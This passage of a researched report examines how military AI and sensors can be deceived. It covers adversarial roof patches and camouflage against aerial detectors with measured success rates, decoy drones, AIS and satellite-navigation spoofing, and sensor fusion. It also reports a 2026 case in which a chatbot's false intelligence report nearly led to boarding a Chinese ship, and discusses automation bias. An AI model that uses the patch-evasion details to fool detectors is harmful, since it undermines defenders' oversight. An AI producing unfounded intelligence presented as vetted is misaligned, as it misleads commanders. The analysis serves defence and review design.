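where *b* is a constant. Suppose *p* starts at 90%, so the left side is 2.2. A patch on the lorry's roof covers 2,000 pixels, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights by 0.2 and brightens the others by 0.2. Each change lowers the sum by only 0.002, but together they lower it by 4, and *p* falls to 14%. If the attacker darkened and brightened pixels at random, the changes would mostly cancel out. The sum would typically move by about 0.09, and *p* would stay close to 90%.

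### Patterned surfaces seen from above

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tested such patterns outdoors on real cars. Their detector was YOLOv3, a widely used model that they trained further on about 20,000 overhead pictures of cars. They filmed three cars from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres above a street, and from a drone 60 metres above a car park. Some cars had a printed sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof, and others had three printed strips on the ground around them.

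The researchers divided the average detection score with the pattern by the average score without it. On the street, cars with a roof sheet kept 20–34% of their normal score, and cars with ground strips kept 43% or 75%. These figures compare detection scores and do not give the share of cars missed. For example, a car that normally scores 0.92 would score 0.23 if it kept a quarter of its score, putting it below the usual threshold of 0.5. If it kept three quarters, it would score 0.69 and the detector would still find it.

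The roof sheets worked less well from higher up. When the cars were stationary in sunlight, the grey car kept 25% of its score at 40 metres and 51% at 60 metres, while the white car kept 29% and 75%. Height may not be the only reason, because the two sites also had different cameras and patterns. Shade made no difference to the grey car and made the pattern slightly more effective on the white one.

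Du and colleagues tested weather only by adding it to pictures with software. With simulated snow, rain, fog and autumn colours, the roof pattern cut scores on the street by 62% instead of 71%. Simulated weather also makes detection less accurate when nobody is attacking. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports that it lowered a similar detector's average precision, a standard measure of accuracy, from 56% to 34%. (The paper's outdoor results match Du's, so they are not a second experiment.) Woo and Lee also found that in clear weather, covering the roof with a random pattern cut average precision from 56% to 20%, and a designed pattern cut it to 6%, so most of the loss came from covering the roof at all.

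The attackers in these experiments knew every weight in the detector, and Du and colleagues designed each pattern using hundreds of photographs of the same street or car park. An army hiding from a foreign satellite would have neither of these advantages.

For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues put a patterned sheet, 1.2 metres square, on the roof of a Jeep and drove it around a desert property in California while a drone filmed it, mostly from about 120 metres up. The patterns had worked well when the researchers pasted them into digital images, but the researchers found no frame of the drone footage in which a pattern worked.

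Scale is the most likely reason. One of the digital patterns was 160 pixels wide in satellite images where each pixel covered 30 centimetres, so it represented an object 48 metres across. The printed sheet was about 40 times narrower. Even in a digital check, shrinking the pattern or the picture by about a tenth removed the pattern's effect. Hartnett and colleagues had not trained most of their patterns to work at different sizes, so a more careful attacker might have done better.

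A printed pattern, however carefully made, cannot fool a detector with detail that the camera does not record. A sheet like Du's covers about 320 pixels if each pixel is 5.6 centimetres wide, which is realistic for a low drone, but only about 11 at 30 centimetres per pixel. Eleven pixels leave an attacker very little room to design a pattern, so small printed patterns are mainly a threat to low-flying drones, and a tarpaulin is an easier way to hide vehicles from a satellite.

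### Tests on newer models

Experiments from 2026 support the same conclusion. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed roof decals using only colours that their own printer could reproduce, and tested them in a simulator. They counted a success when the model found a vehicle without the decal but missed it with the decal. The table shows the results for SegFormer-B0, a model that labels each pixel instead of drawing boxes.

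| Condition | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Camera within 10° of directly overhead | 29% |
| Camera 30–40° from overhead | 7% |
| Camera more than 60° from overhead | 0% |
| Nearly overhead, at 19–30 metres | 69% |
| Nearly overhead, at 50–63 metres | 4% |
| Morning light | 17% |
| Evening light | 11% |

Angle and height mattered far more than light, and the results also varied by model. Compared with an undesigned decal of the same size, the designed decals raised the success rate by about 60 percentage points against one older pixel-labelling model, but by at most 2.6 points against four box-drawing detectors, including the newer YOLOv8n.

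Shrestha and colleagues then printed a decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances equivalent to 21–49 metres. The decal failed in all 21 pairs of pictures. A decal with a true success rate of 13.3% would still fail all 21 times in about 5% of such tests, because (1 − 0.133)²¹ ≈ 0.05. The result is therefore consistent with the 12.1% success rate that the simulator predicted, but the decal is very unlikely to be highly reliable.

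These attacks are less effective when one design has to work in all conditions. When the researchers designed a separate printable decal for each of 24 pictures, all 24 succeeded, but a single decal for every vehicle, height and position succeeded on 42% of the same pictures. An intruder who can edit an image after the camera takes it can tailor the decal to that image, while someone painting a lorry has to use a general design.

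Patterned clothing has had higher success rates. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, designed camouflage against Faster R-CNN, an older detector. In digital tests, Faster R-CNN missed 93% of the people wearing it, YOLOv8 missed 66% and YOLOv9 missed 56%. A pattern designed against YOLOv8 fooled YOLOv9 only 14% of the time, so an attacker who guesses the wrong model may gain little. The training pictures showed people from 2° to 18° above the horizontal, which suits a low drone some distance away but not a satellite. Yan and colleagues also filmed a person in the printed clothes from a drone and reported that the pattern still worked, but they break down those results only by detector and threshold, not by distance or weather.

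Published tests often cover a narrow range of conditions. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, a 2025 paper on patterned vehicles, covers five kinds of simulated weather and light, but only from 5 to 15 metres away. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) notes that tests of drone detectors rarely account for bad weather or the change of seasons. Gaps in weather testing matter to defenders too, because an adversary can wait for conditions such as fog before acting.

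DARPA says that attacks of this kind "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risk to deployed military systems remains largely unknown. Its SABER programme is meant to assess that risk by building a team that attacks the military's own AI. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a two-year plan with four months of preparation, nine months of exercises against driverless ground vehicles and a similar round against drones. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, argues that earlier work focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings.

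SABER's main results are still to come. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract that includes field tests.

### Tyres, wooden launchers and foam drones

Armies at war have used much cruder methods. In 2023 satellite images showed car tyres laid across the wings of Russian bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in September 2024 that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. The tyres break up the aircraft's outline, as the cardboard box did for the Marines, and are large enough for a satellite to see. Nobody has published measurements of how often this works, and the tyres may also have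 been meant as protection. They did not stop Ukrainian drones from striking Russian bombers in June 2025, when the drones' human pilots could see the aircraft on video.

A decoy has the features a detector uses to identify a real target. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukraine's wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles in a few weeks. A good decoy fools people and models for the same reason, so having an analyst recheck the image may not help.

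Russia now flies unarmed decoy drones alongside armed ones of the Shahed type, a slow Iranian-designed drone that carries a warhead and crashes into its target. The most common decoy, the Gerbera, has a body of foam and plywood. Some decoys carry a Luneburg lens, a small device that reflects radar strongly back towards its source and makes the drone look bigger on radar. The Associated Press reported in November 2024 that decoys made up more than half of the drones sent against Ukraine. The main Russian factory was making about 40 unarmed drones and 10 armed ones a day. An armed drone cost an estimated $50,000, and a decoy about a tenth of that.

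The decoys can also affect countries other than the one under attack. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, many of them apparently unarmed Gerberas. NATO fighters shot some down, airports closed, and Poland called for formal consultations with its allies. The alarm was correct in that real drones had crossed the border, but radar could not show whether they carried warheads.

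### The cost of responding to everything

Suppose Russia sends 40 armed drones at $50,000 each and 60 decoys at $5,000 each. The raid costs $2.3 million, only $0.3 million of it for the decoys. The defender cannot tell them apart and shoots at all 100. The table uses round prices for three kinds of interceptor and assumes every engagement succeeds. The last column assumes each armed drone that gets through does $1 million of damage.

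| Interceptor | Cost per target | Cost of all 100 | Spent on decoys | Share that must be armed for firing to pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large air-defence missile | $4 million | $400 million | $240 million | Never pays |
| Short-range missile | $450,000 | $45 million | $27 million | 45% |
| Two small interceptor drones | $6,000 | $0.6 million | $0.36 million | 0.6% |

Each dollar that Russia spends on decoys costs the defender $90 with short-range missiles and $1.20 with interceptor drones. The final column is the cost of a shot divided by the damage it prevents, which is 45% for short-range missiles. If only 40% of the drones were armed, a defender who cared only about money would stop firing those missiles. Real defenders usually fire anyway, because they also count lives and a power station is worth far more than $1 million.

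Cheap interceptors are a better defence against decoys than a moderately accurate AI classifier. Suppose a model classifies 90% of decoys and 90% of armed drones correctly, and the defender shoots only at drones the model labels "armed". The defender then fires at 36 armed drones and 6 decoys, while four armed drones get through and do $4 million of damage. Using the model saves $26 million if the defender fires short-range missiles. With interceptor drones, it saves only about $350,000, so the defender would do better to ignore the model and shoot at everything.

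The classifier also gives Russia a reason to blur the difference between decoys and attack drones. Some Gerberas reportedly carry small warheads, and others carry cameras that can reveal where the air defences are. If even one decoy in ten is armed, a crew that has learned to let decoys pass will sometimes let a warhead through.

Crews may also run short of time. If they can engage only 60 of the 100 targets before the raid reaches the city, and choose them at random, they will stop about 24 of the 40 armed drones. Without the decoys, they could have engaged all 40. In this case the classifier is worth having even if interceptors are cheap, provided that crews use it to decide which targets to engage first and not which to ignore. They would engage the 42 drones labelled "armed" first, then take their remaining 18 shots at random among the other 58, stopping about one more armed drone. About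 three armed drones would get through instead of 16.

### How ships report their positions

At sea, an adversary can create a decoy without building anything, by broadcasting a false ship position. Large ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which exists mainly to prevent collisions. International rules require it on passenger ships and on most cargo ships above 300 tons that travel between countries. Warships are exempt and often switch it off. Shore stations and satellites pick up the messages, and tracking companies combine them into a path for each ship. Software searches these paths for suspicious behaviour, such as a tanker that stops transmitting near a sanctioned port or two ships that meet in the open sea.

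AIS messages carry no digital signature, so a receiver cannot tell whether the ship named in a message sent it. A crew can transmit a false identity or position to hide a visit to a port. An outsider without a ship or a radio can send invented messages to a tracking service over the internet, which is an indirect attack in the sense used earlier. A ship with an honest crew can also transmit a false position if someone nearby interferes with the satellite navigation that AIS relies on.

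Bjorn Bergman, an analyst with the non-profits SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, reported in 2021 that someone had falsified the tracks of about a hundred European, Russian and US warships since August 2020. He compared tracks with satellite images and found empty sea where the ships were supposed to be. The false position messages also shared features that exposed them, such as appearing only in data from shore stations when satellites should have received them too.

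The case with the clearest risk of escalation came in June 2021, when tracking websites showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen leaving Odesa, in Ukraine, by night and sailing to within about two nautical miles of Russia's naval base at Sevastopol. Webcams showed both ships still tied up in Odesa. Software that checks whether a ship's speed is physically possible would not have helped, because whoever creates a false track can choose a plausible speed. A destroyer can cover the distance of about 300 kilometres in ten hours at an ordinary 16 knots.

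A few days later, on 23 June, the real Defender sailed through waters off Crimea that Russia claims as its own, and Russia said it had fired warning shots. Russian forces had their own radar, so they did not depend on a public website. But a monitoring system that relied on AIS, and had learned from the first episode to discount reports of Defender near Crimea, might have dismissed the real voyage. A false alarm can therefore lead to a missed warning later, even if the same people did not plan both.

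### Satellite navigation in the Gulf

A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position by timing signals from satellites about 20,000 kilometres away. These signals are extremely weak when they arrive, so a low-power transmitter on the ground can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them with false timing (spoofing). Spoofing is worse for a warning system because the receiver reports a wrong position with no sign of a fault, whereas a jammed receiver usually reports that it has lost its position.

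During the Twelve-Day War between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the maritime data company Windward counted almost 1,000 ships a day with disrupted signals in and around the Gulf. Their tracks jumped inland or formed impossible patterns. On 17 June two tankers, Front Eagle and Adalynn, collided and caught fire near the Strait of Hormuz. Two days earlier, tracking data had placed Front Eagle on land in Iran. Emirati authorities attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgement, and it is not clear that the interference contributed.

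Interference on this scale can overwhelm automated monitoring. Suppose software raises an alarm whenever two ships come within 500 metres of each other in open water. If spoofing moves 50 ships to the same false point, every pair appears to be meeting, and the software raises 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 false alarms. The rule is sensible in normal conditions, when each false position creates at most one or two alarms.

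The operator can add a filter that suppresses alerts when many ships' reported positions jump at once, but this also helps anyone who wants to move a ship unobserved during the interference. A smuggler who switches off AIS would normally stand out, but when 1,000 ships have corrupted tracks, the resulting gap looks like another effect of the interference. An adversary planning an attack could therefore benefit from the jamming without falsifying any particular ship's track.

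### Does combining sensors expose the deception?

Military planners often reply that no decoy can fool every sensor at once, and this is largely true. An inflatable tank can look right in a photograph, but it stays cold at night, while a recently driven tank is warm. The deceiver can add a heater, but the decoy also needs metal to reflect radar, radio traffic to suggest a crew, and tracks in the mud. Each addition makes the decoy more expensive and slower to set up. Eventually it costs nearly as much as a cheap vehicle, and the deception is no longer worthwhile.

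Sensors can also check AIS positions directly. When two satellites receive the same radio message, the difference in arrival time shows how much farther the transmitter was from one than from the other. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so accurate clocks and further measurements make it possible to locate the transmitter without relying on the reported position. This would expose a false position whether the crew lied or the ship's receiver was spoofed. Satellites would receive no signal for invented messages sent over the internet. The lack of a signal is more informative for a merchant ship than for a warship, which may have turned its transmitter off.

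The effect of combining sensors depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose an adversary has an independent 30% chance of fooling each of three sensors, whether by making a decoy look real or by hiding a real vehicle.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Chance that a decoy causes a false alarm | Chance that a hidden vehicle causes a missed warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor alone | 30% | 30% |
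| Any of the three detects something | 66% | 3% |
| At least two detect something | 22% | 22% |
| All three detect something | 3% | 66% |

A system with three sensors can almost eliminate either false alarms or missed detections, but only by making the other error more than twice as likely. Requiring two sensors to agree reduces both errors, though less than people might expect. An adversary who knows the rule can choose a deception that exploits it. If all three sensors must agree, for example, a tank commander can prevent an alert by using a good thermal blanket to hide the tank from the thermal sensor alone.

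The figures also assume that sensors err independently, but an adversary will try to fool several at once. A Gerbera decoy flies at about the same speed as a Shahed, has a warm engine and carries a reflector, so it can mislead radar and infrared together. Sound may separate the two better, since the Gerbera's smaller engine should sound different. Ukraine has put thousands of cheap microphones on poles to track drones by their noise, although telling decoys from Shaheds is harder than detecting drones.

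Sensors that seem independent can also share a weakness. If a drone's camera, a coastal radar and AIS all use satellite navigation to place what they detect on a map, or to set their clocks, one spoofing transmitter can disturb all three. The operator may see conflicting positions and not know which is right, or see two sensors give the same false position. A separate clock and a surveyed location protect a fixed radar cheaply, but a moving drone is harder to protect.

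Even without deception, timing can make it hard to check one sensor against another. A satellite photograph of a stretch of sea may be an hour old when a suspicious track appears. A ship travelling at 20 knots covers 37 kilometres in that hour, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 4,300 square kilometres. An empty patch of sea in the photograph is therefore weak evidence that the track is false, and the ship may have moved again by the time a new image arrives. Combining sensors works best on things that stay still, such as parked launchers, and worst on fast-moving threats that leave little time for checking.

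Sensors often disagree even when nobody is deceiving anyone. In a 2024 study in Nature, Fernando Paolo, David Kroodsma and colleagues compared satellite radar images with AIS data and found that about three quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels and more than a fifth of transport and energy vessels did not appear in public tracking data. Some were hiding, but many were not required to transmit. A system that treated every radar contact without an AIS signal as a deception would therefore raise frequent false alarms.

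SABER may provide better evidence than these calculations. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a prospective bidder asks whether defeating a single sensor would be enough, and DARPA replies that the attacking team will have to consider effects on multiple sensors. The ground vehicle in the exercises carries cameras and laser ranging, and the drone carries ordinary and thermal cameras.

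Until such results exist, an owner can at least set stricter rules for alarms that trigger more serious responses. A detection by any one sensor is enough to justify sending a drone for a closer look, because a wasted flight does little harm. Firing a missile or mobilising troops should require agreement between sensors that fail for different reasons. A decoy can still use up the time between these two decisions, even if the drone exposes it.

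## A false AI report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, a report prepared with a chatbot wrongly identified nuclear weapons components on a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and American forces got ready to board it. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) broke the story on 18 September. The reported cause was a chatbot error, and no known adversary was involved. The case is relevant to deliberate deception because a person reading a report is usually the last check before a missile launch or a boarding. An attacker who plants a false report needs to get it past the same people, and this one came close to causing a military operation.

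### From a cargo manifest to aircraft in the air

*AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (ynet, 2026) gives the fullest retelling of CNN's account. An analyst at US Special Operations Command took intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii and entered it into a chatbot. The chatbot drew on both public information and classified intercepts, and its answer about what the ship was carrying was wrong. The analyst had AI rewrite that answer in the usual format of an intelligence report, then sent the report out.

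Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials looked more closely at the report and found that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers reasonably assume that an analyst has weighed the sources behind such a product, whereas they would know that an answer in a chatbot window came from AI.

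This entire account comes from four anonymous people, not all of whom vouched for every detail. The table is based partly on the CNN extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

| Detail | Support |
| --- | --- |
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two, and one other |
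| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| What the ship was carrying | CNN could not find out |
| Whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government system | Unclear |

The Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Many outlets carried the story, but they all repeat CNN's account and so do not corroborate it. CNN's sources also said similar errors had happened before, which would be more worrying than a single near miss, but the published accounts give no examples.

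The accounts also don't identify the officials who caught the error or explain what made them look again, which would be the most useful information for anyone designing a safeguard. It would be reassuring if a routine check before any boarding caught the error, but it may have been caught only because one sceptical officer happened to ask where the claim came from.

It is also not publicly known how the chatbot made the error. Orland (2026), in *AI hallucination of Chinese nuclear components almost led to US military attack*, calls it a hallucination, the usual term for a model making something up. But the chatbot might instead have drawn a bad inference from a real entry, since many parts used in nuclear programmes, such as valves and vacuum pumps, also have ordinary industrial uses. A reviewer can catch an invented fact by checking for a source and finding none. A bad inference is harder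 to catch because the source exists, and the reviewer needs enough technical knowledge to see that it doesn't support the conclusion.

An adversary could try to cause the same error by falsifying a manifest or by publishing a page that links a shipping company to a weapons programme. There is no sign that anyone did so here.

### Why people accept a machine's answer

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in a 1999 experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some students had an automated aid that was usually right. They missed 41% of the events the aid failed to flag, while students without the aid missed only 3% of those events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of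 the time, even though their gauges were accurate.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested the bias in a national security setting. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), they asked representative samples totalling 9,000 adults, in nine countries with AI industries of different sizes, to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. Some participants then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers also varied the difficulty of the task and whether they described the adviser as highly competent or less so. They registered their predictions before collecting the data, which makes it harder to select a favourable result afterwards.

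People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge, then levelled off among those with the most. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how the adviser's competence was described.

If the same curve holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could move them from wariness to overconfidence. That risk matters because, by Orland's account, 1.5 million military personnel have used generative AI tools. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one moment instead of following the same people through a course, so their experiment can't show that training causes the change. Their participants were also ordinary adults answering a survey, not soldiers deciding whether to board a real ship.

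A later paper, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), is more encouraging about military training. It found that a group from the US Military Academy at West Point was less susceptible to automation bias than the general public and had better-calibrated views of AI. It concludes that training in decision-making, and in AI specifically, can reduce the bias. But selection could explain part of the difference, because cadets choose to apply and West Point chooses carefully among applicants.

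Even random advice can mislead people. In a 2024 study in Scientific Reports, Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed volunteers images of enemy combatants and civilians, asked them to tell the two apart, and then had a robot agree or disagree at random. When the robot disagreed, most volunteers reversed their answer. Accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

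Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, those figures were 80% and 20%.

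Under time pressure, the same tendency has led to deaths. On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the battery's software classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The British inquiry found that the operators had about a minute to decide, and that their training had focused on recognising threats and neglected false alarms. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, so the operators had no obvious reason to doubt the computer.

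People can also trust a system without realising it has failed. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a data link for sharing aircraft positions had failed for about three hours that evening, and that the system labelled two returning fighters "unknown". Investigators cited an "expectation and false belief" that the link and the identification equipment were working properly. The crews in both shootdowns relied on a label they could not easily check, as commanders did with the report about the ship, although neither shootdown involved a chatbot.

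### When people stop believing alarms

An organisation embarrassed by a false report may become too sceptical of later ones. The next report of nuclear components on a ship could be true, but an officer who remembers the false one may want more proof than there is time to collect.

Laboratory evidence for this effect is good. In 1995 James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton had volunteers work on a demanding task while alarms sounded, 25%, 50% or 75% of which were genuine. About nine in ten volunteers matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability. This strategy works badly when people can't tell genuine alarms from false ones. If a quarter of alarms are genuine and a person answers a quarter of them, they miss three quarters of the real emergencies on average.

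Tornado warnings provide evidence from outside the laboratory. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared US tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 with the share of local warnings that had been false. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed an estimated 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more. They had to adjust statistically for other differences between places, so the link is less certain than one found in an experiment, but it is consistent with the laboratory results.

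The effect is not inevitable. Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined almost 500 alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of aircraft on converging paths. Nearly half the alerts were false, yet controllers at the centres with more false alerts were no slower and no less likely to respond to real ones. A probable reason is that controllers can check an alert within seconds by looking at the radar screen. Residents who hear a tornado siren, or officers who read a summary of secret intercepts, cannot check as quickly.

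False alarms can also change whose judgement people trust. In spring 1973, Israel partially mobilised when Egypt appeared to be preparing for war, but no attack came. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, had judged war unlikely, so the episode strengthened his standing. He made the same judgement in the autumn, while Egypt disguised its preparations as an exercise. Israel ordered a large mobilisation only on the morning of 6 October, hours before Egypt and Syria attacked. The spring alarm was at most one cause of the delay, since historians also blame a fixed belief that Egypt would not fight without better aircraft and missiles.

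That case involved no AI, but it shows what an adversary could gain from a run of false alarms. When people stop believing a source, the audit record still looks normal, whereas raising an alert threshold leaves a changed setting that someone could find.

Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, warned of a broader loss of trust in August 2026, a month before CNN's story about an analyst in his command. He said adversaries with simple AI tools are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, and with it the country's ability to "generate that unity of effort" needed to deter or resist an attack (Defense One, 2026). Bradley was talking about deliberate deception, but a command's own mistakes can also undermine that confidence.

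### What a human reviewer adds

Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the chatbot's error went ahead under direct human supervision. This is a fair objection to the common promise, also made in a 2023 US declaration on military AI, to keep "a human in the loop". But people also stopped the boarding. The officials who rejected the report probably examined different evidence from the analyst and commanders who accepted it.

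A reviewer who reads only the finished report can check whether it is clear and plausible. Reports from a fluent chatbot usually are, so the reviewer will mostly accept the chatbot's conclusions. Opening the ship's manifest gives the reviewer information that can contradict the report.

Suppose a chatbot produces ten false reports, and three officers review each one in turn without seeing the underlying documents. If each officer catches 10% of the false reports they read, about seven will get past all three, or closer to nine if the officers tend to miss the same errors. A single officer who reads the original documents and catches 80% of the false reports would let through only two, even though three reviews look more rigorous.

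A 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues supports the doubt about extra signatures. It compared two-person crews with people working alone in a similar flight simulator. The crews were just as likely as the individuals to follow wrong instructions from the automation and to miss problems it had not flagged. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss unflagged problems. This matters for warning systems because reviewers have no alert to check when the system fails to issue one.

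There is also some evidence that accountability helps. When Skitka and colleagues told participants they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, participants made fewer errors of both kinds. It matters what analysts are held accountable for, because an analyst judged mainly on speed has a reason to accept whatever the chatbot produces.

People also do better if they commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that this and similar ways of making people think first reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explaining the advice did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so busy staff would be tempted to skip the step. Answering first is only a partial remedy, since participants in both the aircraft and the robot experiments did so,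 and the robot still changed most minds.

The analyst could have written down what the ship's manifest listed before asking the chatbot to interpret it. Judging by the earlier tests on security alerts, asking the chatbot to check its own answer would have been a poor substitute.

Better models can make errors harder to catch, because people are bad at finding rare ones. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers did a search task modelled on airport baggage screening. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewers may therefore be less attentive to a chatbot that errs once in a hundred reports than to one that errs in half of them. Airports address this problem by projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images. An intelligence unit could similarly slip known errors into draft reports and count how many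 its reviewers catch, provided that someone removes the drafts before they reach a commander. The unit could then judge whether its review works, which it can't do just by requiring human approval.

Labelling AI-written reports is easier but probably less effective. Schuler cites CNN's finding that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the output. In this case, a common label would have told commanders an important fact, that AI had written the report. But once most reports carry the label, readers will learn to ignore it. Marking each claim that came from a model and attaching its source document would be more useful, because readers could check the source, here the manifest, in a few seconds.

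Someone still has to read and check the intelligence. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI targeting work, says there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify it. But he also thinks targeting declined as a career over two decades, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which covers an operation that missed a note identifying one target as a school. By 2017 Shanahan could barely find people to do targeting. In March 2026, Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was trying to keep AI users' judgement sharp, or even monitoring how the tools affected them.

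Fully reviewing every AI-assisted report would cancel much of the time saved, so a command has to choose which reports to review fully. A claim that could lead armed personnel to board another power's ship clearly warrants full review. Reviewers should check it before the aircraft take off, while a commander can still wait an hour for an answer.

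## AI in nuclear early warning

The officers who cancelled the boarding of the Chinese ship had time to recheck the report. A nuclear missile fired from Russia reaches the United States in about 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15, so a leader might have only a few minutes to decide whether a warning is real. AI could make these warnings more accurate, but it could also give an adversary new ways to corrupt them.

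### How satellites and radars detect a launch

Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, describes the US system using a 2011 document. US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, released a redacted version in 2018. Some of the equipment has probably changed since 2011, but Hayes argues that the basic design still holds.

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, usually within about a minute of launch. When two satellites view the same exhaust from different angles, software can locate the missile in three dimensions. The exhaust lasts only while the engines burn, typically three to five minutes for a long-range missile. After that, ground radars in North America, Greenland and Britain track the missile by its radio echoes.

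Radars detect a distant launch later than satellites because the Earth is in the way. If *R* is the Earth's radius (6,370 km) and *h* is the missile's height, the greatest distance at which a radar on the ground has a clear line to the missile is

√((*R* + *h*)² − *R*²)

Because of the Earth's curvature, a ground-based radar can detect a missile at a height of 1,000 km only within about 3,700 km. A missile launched from the Russian interior may therefore be ten minutes into its flight before an American radar can confirm it.

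The crews first distinguish launches from background effects such as the aurora or sun glare. They then work out whether each launch threatens anyone and notify the command centres. According to the 2011 document, the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated".

The table gives rough times in minutes after launch. It assumes that a leader must give the order five minutes before the attack lands to fire missiles from their silos in time.

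| | Long-range missile, 30-minute flight | Submarine missile, 12-minute flight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 | 1 |
| Radar confirms it | 10 | 4 |
| Last moment to give the order | 25 | 7 |
| Time left after radar confirmation | 15 | 3 |

Briefings and conference calls use up part of the time in the last row. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide. But no president has to fire before the attack lands, because American submarines at sea would survive it and could retaliate later. A state that keeps most of its weapons in silos faces more pressure to launch on warning.

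### Why two kinds of sensor must agree

The United States looks for confirmation of a missile warning from two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical effects, an approach called dual phenomenology. Satellites detect heat, and radars detect radio echoes. Sunlight that resembles rocket exhaust in satellite data produces no radar echo, and a radar fault produces no heat for a satellite to detect.

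Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 ambiguous events. If their errors are independent, both are wrong together in 0.001 × 0.001, or one event in a million. If every error comes from a corrupted input that they share, both are wrong together in one event in 1,000, and the second sensor adds nothing. For cases in between, let *s* be the share of each sensor's errors that come from the common cause:

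P(both wrong) ≈ 0.001*s* + (0.001(1 − *s*))²

| Share of errors with a common cause | Both sensors wrong | If there are 10,000 ambiguous events a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | Once in 100 years |
| 1% | 11 in 1,000,000 | Once in 9 years |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 10 times a year |

Even a slight overlap removes most of the protection. It could come from a shared clock, a shared server or a model that processes both streams. Requiring agreement also makes missed warnings more likely, as it does with the sensors used against decoys.

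Strategic Command's document describes a separate American network that warns troops abroad of short-range missiles. Because those missiles arrive so quickly, the network is designed for speed, even if that means more false alarms. It shares some satellites and its main ground station with the system that warns the president, and Hayes points out that bad data or an intrusion there could affect both.

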